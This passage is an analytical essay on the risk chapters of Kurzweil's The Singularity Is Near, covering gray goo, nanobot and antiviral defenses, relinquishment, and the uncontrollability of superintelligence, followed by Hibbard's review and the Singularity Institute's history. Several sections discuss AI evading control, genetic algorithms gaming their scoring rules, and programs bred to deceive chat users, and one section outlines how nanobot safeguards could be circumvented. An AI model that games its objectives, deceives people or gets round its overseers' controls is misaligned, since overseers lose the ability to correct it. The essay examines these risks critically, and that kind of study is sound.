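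Kurzweil leaves heat out of both calculations. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of nanobots would release about 100 megajoules. At that rate, nanobots that took about 20 months to consume the biomass would warm the planet by about 4°C. Faster nanobots would run hotter, which would make them easier to detect. If the final doubling took 1,000 seconds, it would heat the Earth's surface to about 2,000 kelvins, and wood can catch fire at 500. Kurzweil's final doubling takes 100 seconds, so the biomass would burn before the nanobots could convert it. He does not mention this in the chapter, although one of his endnotes cites the part of Freitas's paper that explains it.

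Peter McCluskey, commenting on Freitas's analysis, pointed out that an attacker would not have to convert everything. The goo could cut living things into pieces small enough to disable them and leave most of the chemical work for later. People would regard that as total destruction, and it would produce much less heat. Five years before Kurzweil's book, Freitas had published a description of a similar two-phase attack, in which the machines stop copying themselves in the second phase and only destroy. Heat therefore rules out converting the biomass in ninety minutes, but not a fast attack. Kurzweil's mistake made the danger look faster than it could be, which his critics would not have expected of him.

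### The defenses and how to defeat them

Kurzweil's program for defense starts on page 422, and he considers funding its most urgent part. He told Congress that the United States should spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defensive technology, and he wanted most of it to go to antiviral medicine at first. In the questions and answers, he compares the plan to the Manhattan Project. He favors drugs that work against many viruses, because researchers will not have time to develop a separate remedy for each new one. His main candidate is RNA interference, which blocks the RNA that carries instructions from genes to a cell's protein-making machinery. But he warns that under the rules of the time, scientists could not run human trials of defenses against a bioterrorist's virus, and that regulation slowed every other step of their work too.

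Kurzweil also wants a worldwide program that confidentially tests random blood samples for unknown pathogens, to give early warning of an epidemic. He notes that public health authorities had proposed such a program for years but never received enough funding.

For nanotechnology, he begins with the guidelines of the Foresight Institute, a think tank that Drexler founded with Christine Peterson. The guidelines require that artificial replicators be unable to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and call for designs that limit their spread and make them traceable. The institute also proposed making replicators depend on materials not found in nature. Kurzweil thinks these rules would probably prevent accidents but does not expect them to stop someone from deliberately building a weapon.

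Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology researcher, suggested a safeguard called the broadcast architecture. A living cell carries its whole genetic code and can copy itself wherever conditions allow. Merkle's nanobots would have to get their copying instructions from a secure central server, so their operators could stop the copying by switching off the server. Kurzweil said in 2006 that this would make nanotechnology inherently safer than biology.

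Yet Kurzweil had explained in the book how an attacker could get around this safeguard. A properly designed nanobot would not pass its instructions on to its copies, but an attacker could alter the design so that it did. Engineers might respond by giving each nanobot too little memory to hold the full instructions, but the attacker could then add memory. Encryption would help only until someone broke it, as had already happened with the copy protection on music files. Kurzweil concludes that every safeguard works only up to a certain level of sophistication, and that society must therefore keep its defenses ahead of the weapons, "or at least no more than a quick step behind". By his own figures, defenses a quick step behind would be too late against the second phase of a stealthy attack.

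That is why he wants an immune system made of nanobots, which he discusses from page 417. Sentinels throughout the environment would look for rogue replicators, and defenders would multiply to destroy any they found. He says this system must be in place before gray goo becomes possible. Freitas estimated that about 10²¹ monitoring machines, which would fill a cube ten meters on a side, could inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would inspect some 10¹⁹ cells a second. Finding a single intruder would be enough to raise the alarm, so Kurzweil's stealthy nanobots would not stay hidden for long if the monitors could recognize them.

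Kurzweil and Freitas disagreed about whether the defenders should copy themselves. Freitas thought that factories set up in advance could make enough defenders that did not copy themselves. Kurzweil agreed that this would work in the early years but expected that defenders would later have to multiply on the spot. His strongest defense would fill the natural world with self-replicating machines, which the Foresight Institute's guidelines forbid, so on page 411 he asks for an exception to their central rule. He also asks for an exception so that self-replicating probes can explore other solar systems.

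Joy objects that such a system might attack the living world. Kurzweil replies that people are better off with an immune system despite autoimmune disease, and that a person without one would not last more than a few weeks. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject the system just because it could go wrong, but a fault in a planetary system could harm everyone at once, whereas an autoimmune disease harms one patient at a time. Kurzweil also discusses sabotage. He expects software viruses to threaten nanobots as they threaten computers, and he writes that the stakes will be "immeasurably greater" once software controls the world's nanobot immune system.

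His program also endangers freedom. He warns that a government or an extremist group could put trillions of undetectable nanobots into a water supply and use them to watch people or even control their thoughts. Yet he expects governments to have "a legitimate need on occasion" to monitor the software running inside people's bodies and brains. He calls the potential for abuse obvious and asks for a middle road, but gives little detail about it beyond calling for oversight by courts and legislatures.

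### How much to relinquish

Kurzweil accepts relinquishment "at the right level", and most of his argument is about what that level is. He again rejects Kaczynski's call to abandon modern technology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben argued that people already had enough technology, and compared it to beer, saying that one is good but eight are a mistake. Kurzweil replies that the comparison leaves out everyone who still suffers from diseases and poverty that further progress could relieve.

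He also opposes "broad relinquishment", his term for giving up a single field such as nanotechnology. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), his reply to Joy in the magazine *Interactive Week*, he had already argued that such developments were inevitable and had called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. *The Singularity Is Near* gives three reasons for his opposition. Nanotechnology results from miniaturization across all of industry, in many projects with different aims, so only a totalitarian government could stop it. Stopping it would deny people cures and wealth. A ban would also drive the work underground, leaving most of the expertise with the least responsible people and responsible scientists without the tools to develop defenses.

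The last argument is much stronger for viruses than for nanobots. If a college laboratory can make a dangerous virus, a ban on genetic engineering would stop work on defenses while many attackers could continue. But Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to come from hundreds of small steps by laboratories around the world. Under a ban, a secret group would lose most of that help, so the ban might delay nanotech weapons as well as the defenses against them.

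Kurzweil takes a similar position on the precautionary principle, which he describes as a rule against taking an action with unknown consequences if some scientists see even a small risk of profound harm. He agrees with the concern behind it, writing that people need the highest possible confidence in their defenses because nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that ends humanity. But he thinks the principle leaves out the harm from doing nothing. He prefers Max More's "proactionary principle" of weighing the risks of acting against the risks of not acting.

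More's version, however, fits Kurzweil's program poorly. In an endnote, Kurzweil reproduces More's rule that known and proven threats should take precedence over hypothetical ones. Engineered plagues and gray goo were both hypothetical in 2005, yet he wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars a year defending against such threats. He even applies the precautionary principle himself to particle accelerators. He thinks an experiment is very unlikely to set off a catastrophic chain reaction, but still wants physicists to analyze the possibility before they run new kinds of experiments.

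Kurzweil supports fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous designs while the rest of the field continues. His examples are nanobots that can copy themselves in nature, with his two exceptions, and nanobots that carry their own copying instructions. He and Joy also objected to publishing the genomes of dangerous pathogens, an objection that fits the same approach.

Kurzweil also accepts short, well-defined moratoriums. In the 1970s biologists paused gene splicing for ten months until they had agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference, and he reports no accidents in the thirty years that followed. But he says moratoriums are unlikely to be necessary for nanotechnology. His reason may be that the ethical debate had started decades before the dangerous applications, but his conclusion is still surprising because he considers nanobots a greater threat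 than viruses.

Joy wanted something similar. In a private e-mail that Kurzweil describes, Joy said that people had misread him as favoring broad relinquishment. He wanted to limit the technologies that were too dangerous, for example by prohibiting self-replicating nanotechnology, and he hoped to regulate lightly before a catastrophe led to harsher rules. By then he was a venture capitalist investing in nanotechnology for renewable energy. Kurzweil calls Joy's proposal on nanotechnology reasonable, apart from the two exceptions.

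The clarification is narrower than Joy's essay, which sought to limit knowledge as well as products. Kurzweil was fair to report it, because readers who knew only the essay or the public debates would have thought the two men disagreed more than they did. He writes that they still differed on the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad or narrow the restrictions should be.

### Computer viruses and slow regulators

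Kurzweil's confidence that defenders can keep up relies heavily on the example of computer viruses. When they first appeared, people feared they would destroy computer networks. Instead, programmers in an almost unregulated industry countered each new virus as it came, and the damage has stayed small compared with the benefits of computers. One objection is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. Kurzweil replies that this strengthens his case, because fewer people would be willing to release something deadly, and society would work much harder to stop it.

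He is probably right about both, but having fewer attackers does not help enough if one successful attack can be fatal. A defense that stops 999 of 1,000 attacks would be excellent for office computers, but if the attacks were engineered plagues, the one that got through could still cause a catastrophe. Kurzweil emphasizes that some terrorists do not value their own survival, so fear of the consequences will not deter all of them.

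The comparison also conflicts with Kurzweil's statement that nobody can rely on trial and error against existential risks. Programmers improved antivirus software by learning from new viruses that had already infected some machines. Owners could then wipe those machines and restore their files. Kurzweil expects a nanobot immune system to develop in the same piecemeal way, even without a deliberate effort. His comparison gives good reason to think that defenders will respond quickly, but much less reason to think that they will survive the first attack.

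Kurzweil sees regulation as an important difference between software and medicine. Scientists who develop a vaccine need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while a bioterrorist does not. He estimates that new health technologies are delayed by five to ten years, and says each year's delay in treatments for heart disease causes a million American deaths. He therefore wants regulators to approve treatments faster and the public to tolerate more risk.

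Kurzweil is right that drug approval burdens defenders and not attackers, which could be disastrous in an epidemic. But he overstates the case when he writes that the regulations "do not impede the malevolent use of technology". Rules about who may handle a pathogen or publish its genome do hinder attackers, and he supports some rules of that kind. His figure for heart disease includes the lives that good treatments would have saved sooner, but not the people whom regulators protected from bad ones. Defenders also need testing to find out whether a drug works, and giving a harmful antiviral to a whole population would be a disaster. His argument supports a fast route for emergency drugs and vaccines better than looser rules for medicine in general.

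Even with no FDA, medicine would respond more slowly than software. A programmer can test a fix in hours and send it to millions of computers at almost no cost, while a vaccine maker has to manufacture every dose and someone has to deliver it.

### Nanotechnology after 2005

In 2005 many scientists doubted that nanobots of this kind were possible. The best known was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. Drexler had proposed a molecular assembler, a machine that would build almost any product by placing molecules precisely. Smalley argued that its robotic fingers would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. He also complained that Drexler and people around him had "scared our children" with stories about self-replicating nanobots.

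In chapter 5 Kurzweil defends Drexler, arguing that his design does not use such fingers and that living cells already assemble molecules precisely. He also thinks Smalley was wrong to reassure the public by calling the machines impossible, because someone who denies the danger also denies the benefits and will not guide research toward safety.

Drexler, who had coined the term "gray goo", had become less worried about it. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued that factories could make products on the molecular scale without free-living replicators. The same year, the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged self-replicating machines too far off to concern regulators. Kurzweil accepted that factories might not need such machines, but he thought that armies, space explorers and the immune system itself would. Despite his reputation for optimism,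 he was more worried about gray goo than Drexler was, and in 2006 he still insisted that "Grey goo is a possibility".

His dates for nanotechnology have held up badly. He expected it to mature in the 2020s, with tabletop factories that could make almost any product and nanobots that patrolled the bloodstream, and he thought work on specific defenses would have to begin in the late 2010s. As of the end of 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler or a self-replicating nanobot. The delay has postponed the danger of gray goo, but also the nanobots that were supposed to defeat engineered viruses this decade. AI has meanwhile advanced much faster, so the danger from AI, the last in his chain, may well arrive before the danger from nanotechnology.

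## Strong AI in The Singularity Is Near and Bill Hibbard's objection

Kurzweil thought strong AI would be the most dangerous of the three GNR technologies, but he wrote far less about its dangers than about those of viruses and nanobots. In chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, the passages on AI's dangers total about 700 words, roughly a twentieth of the chapter. He offers no calculation like the one for gray goo and no account of what a hostile AI might do. His reasons for thinking AI dangerous are mostly in chapter 5, where his main subject is how people will build it.

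### An intelligence that nobody can control

Kurzweil writes in chapter 5 that a more intelligent process will inherently outcompete a less intelligent one, which makes intelligence "the most powerful force in the universe". He also writes there that people can at least try to manage nanobots, which are not necessarily intelligent, but that "superintelligence innately cannot be controlled".

Kurzweil's dates make this worse, because he expects full molecular manufacturing around 2025 and strong AI around 2029. The first strong AI would therefore arrive in a world that already had machines for turning information into physical products. He gives these dates while discussing which technology will help produce the other, but does not mention that a hostile AI could use the machines too.

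Kurzweil also does not ask, after the sentence about control, what an uncontrolled superintelligence might do. Later in the chapter he jokes about people's dependence on AI. He writes that if all the world's AI systems stopped working, banks would close and most transportation would stop, but that the systems are not yet smart enough to organize such a conspiracy.

The quotations Kurzweil chose to introduce the subject lean toward hope. In chapter 1, he quotes Good's statement that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but stops just before Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In chapter 5, he quotes a 2003 essay by Bostrom on the disease and poverty that a superintelligence could end. In the same essay, Bostrom also warns of a superintelligence that fills the Earth with paperclip factories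 because its only goal is to make paperclips.

In a conversation at the end of chapter 1, Kurzweil explains why he expects superintelligent machines to treat people well. George, a machine intelligence from 2048, tells Molly that his kind feel reverence for their biological heritage. Molly says this would make her a "revered pet", and a character named after Ned Ludd, the legendary Luddite leader, points out that Kaczynski predicted the same thing. Molly also worries that she would waste matter and energy that the machines could use to run a billion faster minds. Kurzweil replies that the whole biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so the machines would give up almost nothing by preserving all of it. He compares this to people's efforts to preserve the rain forest, and Molly says this is what she was afraid of.

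The argument that sparing people would take few resources is a good one if the machines value people at least a little. A machine that did not value them at all would have no reason to give up even a few resources, and it would probably use the matter on Earth first because it is nearest.

### How soon AI could run away

Kurzweil accepts the logic of runaway AI, in which machines improve their own design and each generation needs less time to produce the next. Some people concluded from this that superintelligence would follow almost as soon as a machine reached the human level. Kurzweil calls his own view "only slightly different", but he expects superintelligence to take about fifteen years longer.

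Kurzweil reasons that a machine that has just passed the Turing test would resemble a hundred people from a shopping mall. He writes that a template of the human mind would not help these people much, and neither would thinking faster or remembering more, at least not immediately. He thinks machines will spend the 2030s acquiring the skills and knowledge of trained scientists and engineers, and he expects the extraordinary expansion in the mid-2040s.

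Other parts of chapter 5 make such a long delay hard to believe, because they describe two advantages AIs would have over the people from the shopping mall. Kurzweil says an AI could complete a twenty-year human education in weeks or less. Only one AI would have to master each skill, because the others could load what it had learned.

He also describes a test proposed by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, in which a machine has to pass for an elite scientist while another expert in the same field questions it. Kurzweil says machines that can do this could improve their own designs, and he expects them to succeed in some fields at about the same time as they pass the Turing test. He treats the 2030s as a period of consolidation because he expects success in every field to take longer. But an AI could work on AI without first mastering astrophysics or molecular biology. If computer science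 were among the first fields, then by Kurzweil's own reasoning the runaway could begin around 2029.

There could still be a delay if better AI also required new chips and factories, which take years to build. That would fit Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he derived from the growth of hardware, but he does not make this argument in the passage.

The length of the delay matters for safety because a slow rise would give people time to find faults in AI while they could still correct them, and to begin merging with it. At the end of chapter 5, Kurzweil writes that human scientists and engineers, their minds greatly amplified by machines, will extend intelligence further. In the runaway passage, the AIs do this themselves. His hopes fit the first version much better, but he does not say how people will make sure it happens.

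### Programs that took shortcuts

Chapter 5 also contains evidence of danger, though Kurzweil does not treat it that way. In his survey of AI methods he explains genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution. The computer generates thousands of random designs and scores each one. It keeps the best, combines them in pairs, adds some random changes and scores the results, repeating the process until the designs stop improving much. The programmer writes the scoring rule but does not design the solution.

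Jon Bird, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning design was instead a simple radio that picked up a hum from a nearby computer. It worked only in the exact spot on the table where the algorithm had found it. Torsten Reil, an Oxford scientist, gave animated creatures simulated muscles and used the same method to make them walk. Some moved forward by crawling or turning somersaults instead.

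Kurzweil comments that users of genetic algorithms must be careful what they ask for. He means this as advice to engineers, but it also applies to safety. Bird's radio and Reil's somersaulting creatures scored well without doing what their designers wanted. This flaw only wastes a little time in a weak program, but a superintelligence that had it would pursue the wrong goal with great skill, and by Kurzweil's account nobody could control it. All the premises of this argument appear in one chapter, but Kurzweil does not combine them.

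Kurzweil is just as untroubled by an idea from Cory Doctorow's science-fiction novel *usr/bin/god*, in which programs pose as people in online chat rooms and score higher the longer they go unchallenged. A genetic algorithm then breeds the best ones. His main objection is that the scoring would be slow, and he suggests that the method might help with the last steps toward passing the Turing test. The method would also select programs for their ability to deceive people who did not know they were part of a test.

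### Kurzweil's argument in chapter 8

Kurzweil returns to the dangers of AI in chapter 8, after his discussion of existential risks. He says intelligent robots may make great assistants, then asks who can be sure they will stay "reliably friendly to mere biological humans". He considers proposals for Friendly AI useful for discussion but does not think anyone can yet guarantee that an AI will have human ethics and values.

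On page 420, Kurzweil explains that the broadcast architecture, which would make nanobots get their copying instructions from a central server, cannot protect people from AI because it works only on nanobots that are not intelligent enough to get around it. He also reports Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers must "get it right the first time". Kurzweil concludes that there will be no absolute protection from AI.

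His own strategy is the last item in the defense program, on page 424. He begins by saying that everything else in the program will be inadequate against a dangerous AI. He then proposes to make it as likely as possible that future AI will share values such as liberty and tolerance, by fostering those values in human society. "If this sounds vague, it is," he adds. His reasoning across the two passages has five steps:

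1. A greater intelligence will always find a way around measures that a lesser intelligence devised.
2. Strong AI will be more intelligent than people, so no purely technical safeguard will work against it.
3. People's safety will therefore depend on what the AI values.
4. AI will come from many different projects, will be part of society and will merge with human bodies and brains, so it will reflect human values.
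5. The best protection is therefore to keep markets open and to strengthen good values in society now.

The first step is too strong, because no amount of intelligence can recover a message properly encrypted with a secret random key of the same length. But Kurzweil's argument does not need the word "always". If people cannot count on containing a superintelligence, its values matter a great deal.

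The fourth step is the weakest. Kurzweil calls the argument for free markets "subtle" and does not spell it out. He seems to mean that customers will accept or reject each small improvement, so AI that serves people well will spread and harmful AI will not. But customers can reject only the faults they notice, and many will put up with a product that harms someone else. Markets also work by trial and error, and Kurzweil says elsewhere in the chapter that nobody can rely on trial and error against existential risks. A carmaker can recall a car that turns out to have a dangerous fault, but Kurzweil has just repeated Yudkowsky's point that nobody can recall a self-improving AI.

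Kurzweil compares the open market only with "secretive government programs", which he expects to lead to underground development in which the dangerous uses dominate. He does not consider public regulation of AI here, although he accepts safety rules and regulatory oversight for other dangerous technologies.

He also becomes less sure of the outcome as the book goes on. On page 420, he writes that AI will reflect human values "because it will be us". On page 424, he expects the mixture of biological and machine intelligence to give way eventually to entirely nonbiological intelligence, and says only that "it is to be hoped" that human values will remain influential. In the next paragraph, he mentions that people do not seem to agree on what those values should be.

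In the conversation that ends the chapter, Molly asks about strong AI. Kurzweil says the good news is that it will be smart enough to help protect people from hostile nanobots. Ned Ludd adds, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil agrees.

### Hibbard's review

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard (2005), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called the book good, but his main complaint was that it failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI. He did not doubt the forecasts, and he agreed that the new technologies promised much longer lives and greater intelligence. He praised Kurzweil as the leading educator on the subject and for that reason wanted him to tell the public more about the risks.

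Hibbard was puzzled that Kurzweil's section on dangers (pages 397 to 400) describes scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. He responded to the claim on page 420 that AI "will be us" by asking, "But which of us?" He expected the answer to be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later if those people allowed it.

Without regulation, Hibbard argued, AI would extend the existing military and economic competition between people. Differences in intelligence between people would become greater than the present difference between people and their pets. The most intelligent would still have all their competitive instincts, and they would respect other people about as much as people now respect pets. Hibbard thought this would happen whether AI improved its owners' brains or remained a separate machine that served them. If he was right, merging with AI would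 not remove the danger, because a merged person could share the values of one human being and still threaten all the others.

Kurzweil has a partial answer in chapter 9, which Hibbard does not discuss. He grants that the rich may get new technologies first but says prices fall so fast that everyone soon has them almost free. This would improve life for the poor, but it would not close the gap. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a person who spends a thousand times as much as his neighbor is about ten years ahead, because ten doublings multiply the power by about a thousand. He stays ten years ahead as long as he keeps outspending his neighbor by that much. A thousand times the computing power may not make someone a thousand times more capable, but Kurzweil assumes in his forecasts that more computing power brings much greater intelligence.

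Hibbard took some encouragement from a remark by Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, which Kurzweil quotes on page 470. Fuerth predicted that most Americans would not sit still while an elite uploaded itself into a "cyberspace paradise". Hibbard wanted the public to understand the choice before such an elite existed.

He also objected to Kurzweil's faith in the market. By Kurzweil's reasoning, nuclear weapons also reflect human values and need no regulation, because people build and control them, but hardly anyone would have left them to an open market. Hibbard pointed out that Kurzweil and Joy had just argued in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus. He thought AI was much more dangerous than viruses or nuclear weapons, and that democratic societies should manage it by rules they agreed on together and try to extend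 those rules to other countries.

The comparison shows that Kurzweil was inconsistent, though not that the same rules would work for AI. Inspectors can look for uranium and enrichment plants, but a program is easy to copy and hide, and in 2005 nobody knew which programs would lead to strong AI. Kurzweil could have defended his position by saying that AI is hard to regulate, but he had argued instead that the market would do better.

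Hibbard's most important objection is to the second step of Kurzweil's reasoning, that no purely technical strategy can work because a greater intelligence will get around any measure that a lesser one devises. Hibbard replied that this is not true if engineers design the AI so that it does not want to get around the measures. Kurzweil had thought of a safeguard as something that people put around an AI, and had not considered that choosing its motives is also a technical task.

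Like Hibbard, Kurzweil wanted AI to have good values. He expected it to pick them up from society and from the people it merged with, while Hibbard wanted engineers to build them in.

Hibbard's method requires engineers to know how to describe the motives they want, and the radio and the somersaulting creatures in chapter 5 show how easily such descriptions can go wrong. Hibbard met this difficulty in his own work. In 2012 he published a note on an error in a design for safe superintelligent machines that he had proposed in a 2001 column. Still, his objection requires only that a workable design be possible, and Kurzweil had ruled that out without giving a reason that applied to such a design.

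Hibbard expected that some people would build AIs that broke the rules. He wanted to put resources into AIs that followed them, which could then help find and eliminate the others. He noted that this was very similar to Kurzweil's plan for defending against viruses and nanobots, in which defenders have to stay ahead of attackers. Kurzweil had described those defenses as very difficult but necessary, and Hibbard saw no reason to treat AI differently. Hibbard's plan has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, since the safe AIs would have to be built before the dangerous ones and be at least nearly as capable.

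### Kurzweil's later answers

Kurzweil has since moved toward Hibbard's position on both regulation and design. In 2017 he attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for gene splicing in 1975. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for research and policy. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a magazine essay adapted from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) praised the principles that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided and that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. He reported that two others, on explaining what AI systems do, had counterparts in the commitments technology companies made to the US government in 2023.

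In the essay he calls for AI systems that are "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing". He does not think explanations alone can achieve this. If a program far better than any human at the board game Go explained its decisions, even the best player would not entirely understand them. He expects the same to be true of most decisions made by a superintelligence. He therefore sees promise in research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which aims to make an AI report all the relevant information it has rather than what it thinks people want to hear.

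This is a technical strategy, and in 2005 Kurzweil had said that no purely technical strategy would work. He does not mention the change. He may still think technical work is not enough, since he goes on to say that the most important way to keep AI safe is to improve human government and social institutions. But he calls such research promising, so he no longer believes that a lesser intelligence can do nothing useful about a greater one. He also writes that people are "not doomed to failure in controlling these perils", which is much more hopeful than his statement that superintelligence innately cannot be controlled.

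Kurzweil is also friendlier to regulation, though he still thinks it very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI capability. He welcomes the European Union's AI Act and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged to put safety first in developing AI. He expects early rules to contain mistakes and says the key question is how quickly governments can learn from them. He also describes how competition could cause harm. Superintelligence could decide a war and would bring enormous economic benefits, so military powers have strong reasons to race for it and may neglect safety. In 1999 and 2005 he had mostly treated competition as a reason nobody could stop the technology.

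Kurzweil still makes the market argument, but now introduces it as "one hopeful argument". He also repeats the claim that AI "will be us", now qualified by "in an important sense". Near the end of the essay, he comes close to answering Hibbard's question about which people he means. He wants the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed", so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole, but he does not explain how to achieve this. Wide distribution would also give those powers to attackers, a problem he raises himself when he notes that a drone delivering medicine to a hospital could later carry a bomb there.

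Kurzweil ends with the example of nuclear weapons, saying that humanity found the wisdom not to use them. He overlooks the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945. His claim also fits poorly with chapter 8 of the 2005 book, where he reported that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between 33 and 50 percent. If Kennedy was right, people survived partly by luck. Hibbard had used the same example against Kurzweil, because governments, not markets, have controlled nuclear weapons.

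### Merger as a temporary safeguard

Other researchers have taken Kurzweil's idea of merging with machines seriously as a safety measure. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what Kurzweil calls strong AI, and divides them into actions by society, external constraints on an AI, and constraints in its internal design. The survey covers more than 250 references and first appeared as a report from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. Kurzweil's remark that a greater intelligence gets around a lesser one's measures applies mainly to external constraints, while Hibbard's reply concerns internal design.

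Sotala and Yampolskiy classed human enhancement among the actions society could take, as a way for people to remain competitive with AGIs and keep the machines from acquiring too much power. In a later version of the survey, they listed merging with machines among the short-term proposals that deserved further study, along with regulation, confinement and designs that make an AI easier to control from outside. For the long term, they preferred AIs that learn human values and AIs built to be like humans.

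This gives merger a smaller role than Kurzweil does, and his own forecasts suggest why. Once the machine part of a merged mind does nearly all the thinking, the biological part can no longer keep it in check, so the person's safety depends on whether the machine part has kept the person's values. Merger therefore only postpones the problem of designing a machine with good values.

The merger of people with machines may also come too late. In his 2024 essay, Kurzweil expects people to begin adding machine intelligence to their own decision-making in the 2030s and to do most of their thinking outside their biological brains by the late 2030s. He still expects strong AI by 2029. On that timetable, the first human-level machines will exist before people have started to merge with them, so he cannot argue that those machines are safe because they are us. His argument needs machine intelligence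 to rise slowly enough in the 2030s for people to catch up.

### What Hibbard reported and what he left out

Hibbard quotes the book accurately and gives page numbers, but he overstates one comparison. He writes that Kurzweil and Joy prefer "secretive government programs" for viruses. His evidence is that they opposed publishing one genome, but Kurzweil's plan for viruses also includes a large public investment in medicines and a worldwide program of blood testing.

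Hibbard says in his review that Kurzweil described the dangers of genetics and nanotechnology in detail, along with possible defenses, but he does not mention that Kurzweil considered AI the worst danger of the three. Hibbard is right that pages 397 to 400 contain no scenario for AI, but in the section that begins on page 400, Kurzweil ranks unfriendly AI above hostile nanobots and refers readers to page 420. Hibbard also does not mention the paragraph where Kurzweil doubts that anyone can guarantee an AI with human values.

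Hibbard does not quote Kurzweil's sentence in chapter 5 that superintelligence cannot be controlled, but he does quote the similar claim on page 424, so his readers know that Kurzweil had no technical answer. The quotation begins immediately after Kurzweil admits that his strategy sounds vague, and Hibbard does not mention Kurzweil's later admission that it is "certainly not foolproof". Without these admissions, Kurzweil seems more satisfied with his answer than he was. Including them would also have helped Hibbard's case, since Kurzweil was conceding much of what Hibbard set out to show.

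Hibbard accepts that AI will far surpass people and that some people may merge with it. He disagrees with Kurzweil over why those people would then look after everyone else. Kurzweil's answer in 2005 was that they would have good values if society did, and he left it to society to acquire those values in time.

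## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky, like Hibbard, came to think that engineers would have to design good values into an AI. He and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. Designing good values into it became the institute's central aim only later. Kurzweil expected AI to pick up its values from society, yet he became the institute's most famous ally and spoke at its conference every year from 2006 to 2012.

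### Adviser, keynote speaker and absent director

Kurzweil first helped the institute as a publisher. In May 2001 his website, KurzweilAI.net, carried *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that referred readers to the institute's site for a book-length explanation. According to Wikipedia's 2005 article on the institute, preserved in a blog post titled *Yudkowsky* (2005), the popularity of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and a book by Moravec contributed to the institute's early growth. Kurzweil joined the advisory board in late 2004, according to the same article, shortly after Bostrom joined in October. An old Wikipedia article is weak evidence for a date, but the institute's own announcements show that it was working with Kurzweil by summer 2005.

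In August 2005 the institute used Kurzweil's new book to raise money. In *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, its executive director, Tyler Emerson (2005), offered a signed advance copy to anyone who gave $200 or more, and Kurzweil promised to add $200 for each of the first five such donors. Emerson praised Kurzweil's "20-year track record of accurate predictions", but also included the passage in which Kurzweil calls the singularity neither utopian nor dystopian. The appeal also carried praise from Bill Gates and a comment by Joy, who recommended the book but said he differed from Kurzweil on "the balance of promise and peril".

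The partnership was closest at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford University on May 13, 2006. MIRI's conference page, *Singularity Summit*, names the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as its founders. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted to a mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, announced Kurzweil as keynote speaker and his website as a co-sponsor. It also assigned each speaker a question. Kurzweil was to discuss whether the "take off" would be gradual or rapid and how humans would "stay in control", and Yudkowsky was to discuss how people could shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity.

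Kurzweil drew much of the audience. When the host of the 2009 Summit introduced him as the reason everyone was there, the correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009) saw some truth in it, since his books had done so much to interest people in the subject. (A few people tried to start a standing ovation, but it did not catch on.)

Kurzweil lent the institute his name and his audience and sat on its board of directors, but there is little sign that he had any say in its work. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the life-extension site Fight Aging!, reported his appointment to the board in 2007, and in January 2008 the institute still listed him among its five directors. In *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of the period, JoshuaFox (2013) wrote that Kurzweil had served on the board in varying capacities until 2010. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, replied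 in a comment that Kurzweil had probably attended one meeting at most. Judging from the minutes, Muehlhauser thought that Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and that Kurzweil had not known he was a director for most of the time he was one. Muehlhauser had not been there himself, but he had no obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing.

### Why the institute changed its name

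Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that in February 2009 Kurzweil announced he was starting a school of that name. Its first session would bring some 40 students to NASA's Ames campus in Silicon Valley to study fast-moving technologies and their use against problems such as poverty and disease. Kurzweil also had ties to the Singularity Institute, which was in the same part of California.

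In December 2012 the university acquired the Summit. According to MIRI (2013), the institute agreed as part of the deal to change its name "to avoid brand confusion". It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on January 30, 2013. In the announcement, the institute said its mission remained the same and did not mention any quarrel with Kurzweil's ideas. JoshuaFox added that the university had paid for the whole "Singularity" brand as well as the conference.

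The institute had other reasons to welcome the change. Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or partisan. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described the previous twelve years as largely a period of building a movement through programs such as the Summit, and announced a major transition. The January announcement described this transition as a singular focus on research.

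Some supporters had also come to feel that the Summit was a poor fit for the institute. JoshuaFox thought it had always suited the university better, because speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. He reported that Yudkowsky called what the university did "technoyay". In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a discussion of the new name on the forum LessWrong, one member said that "Singularity" had pretty much lost its meaning anyway.

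### Three ideas under one word

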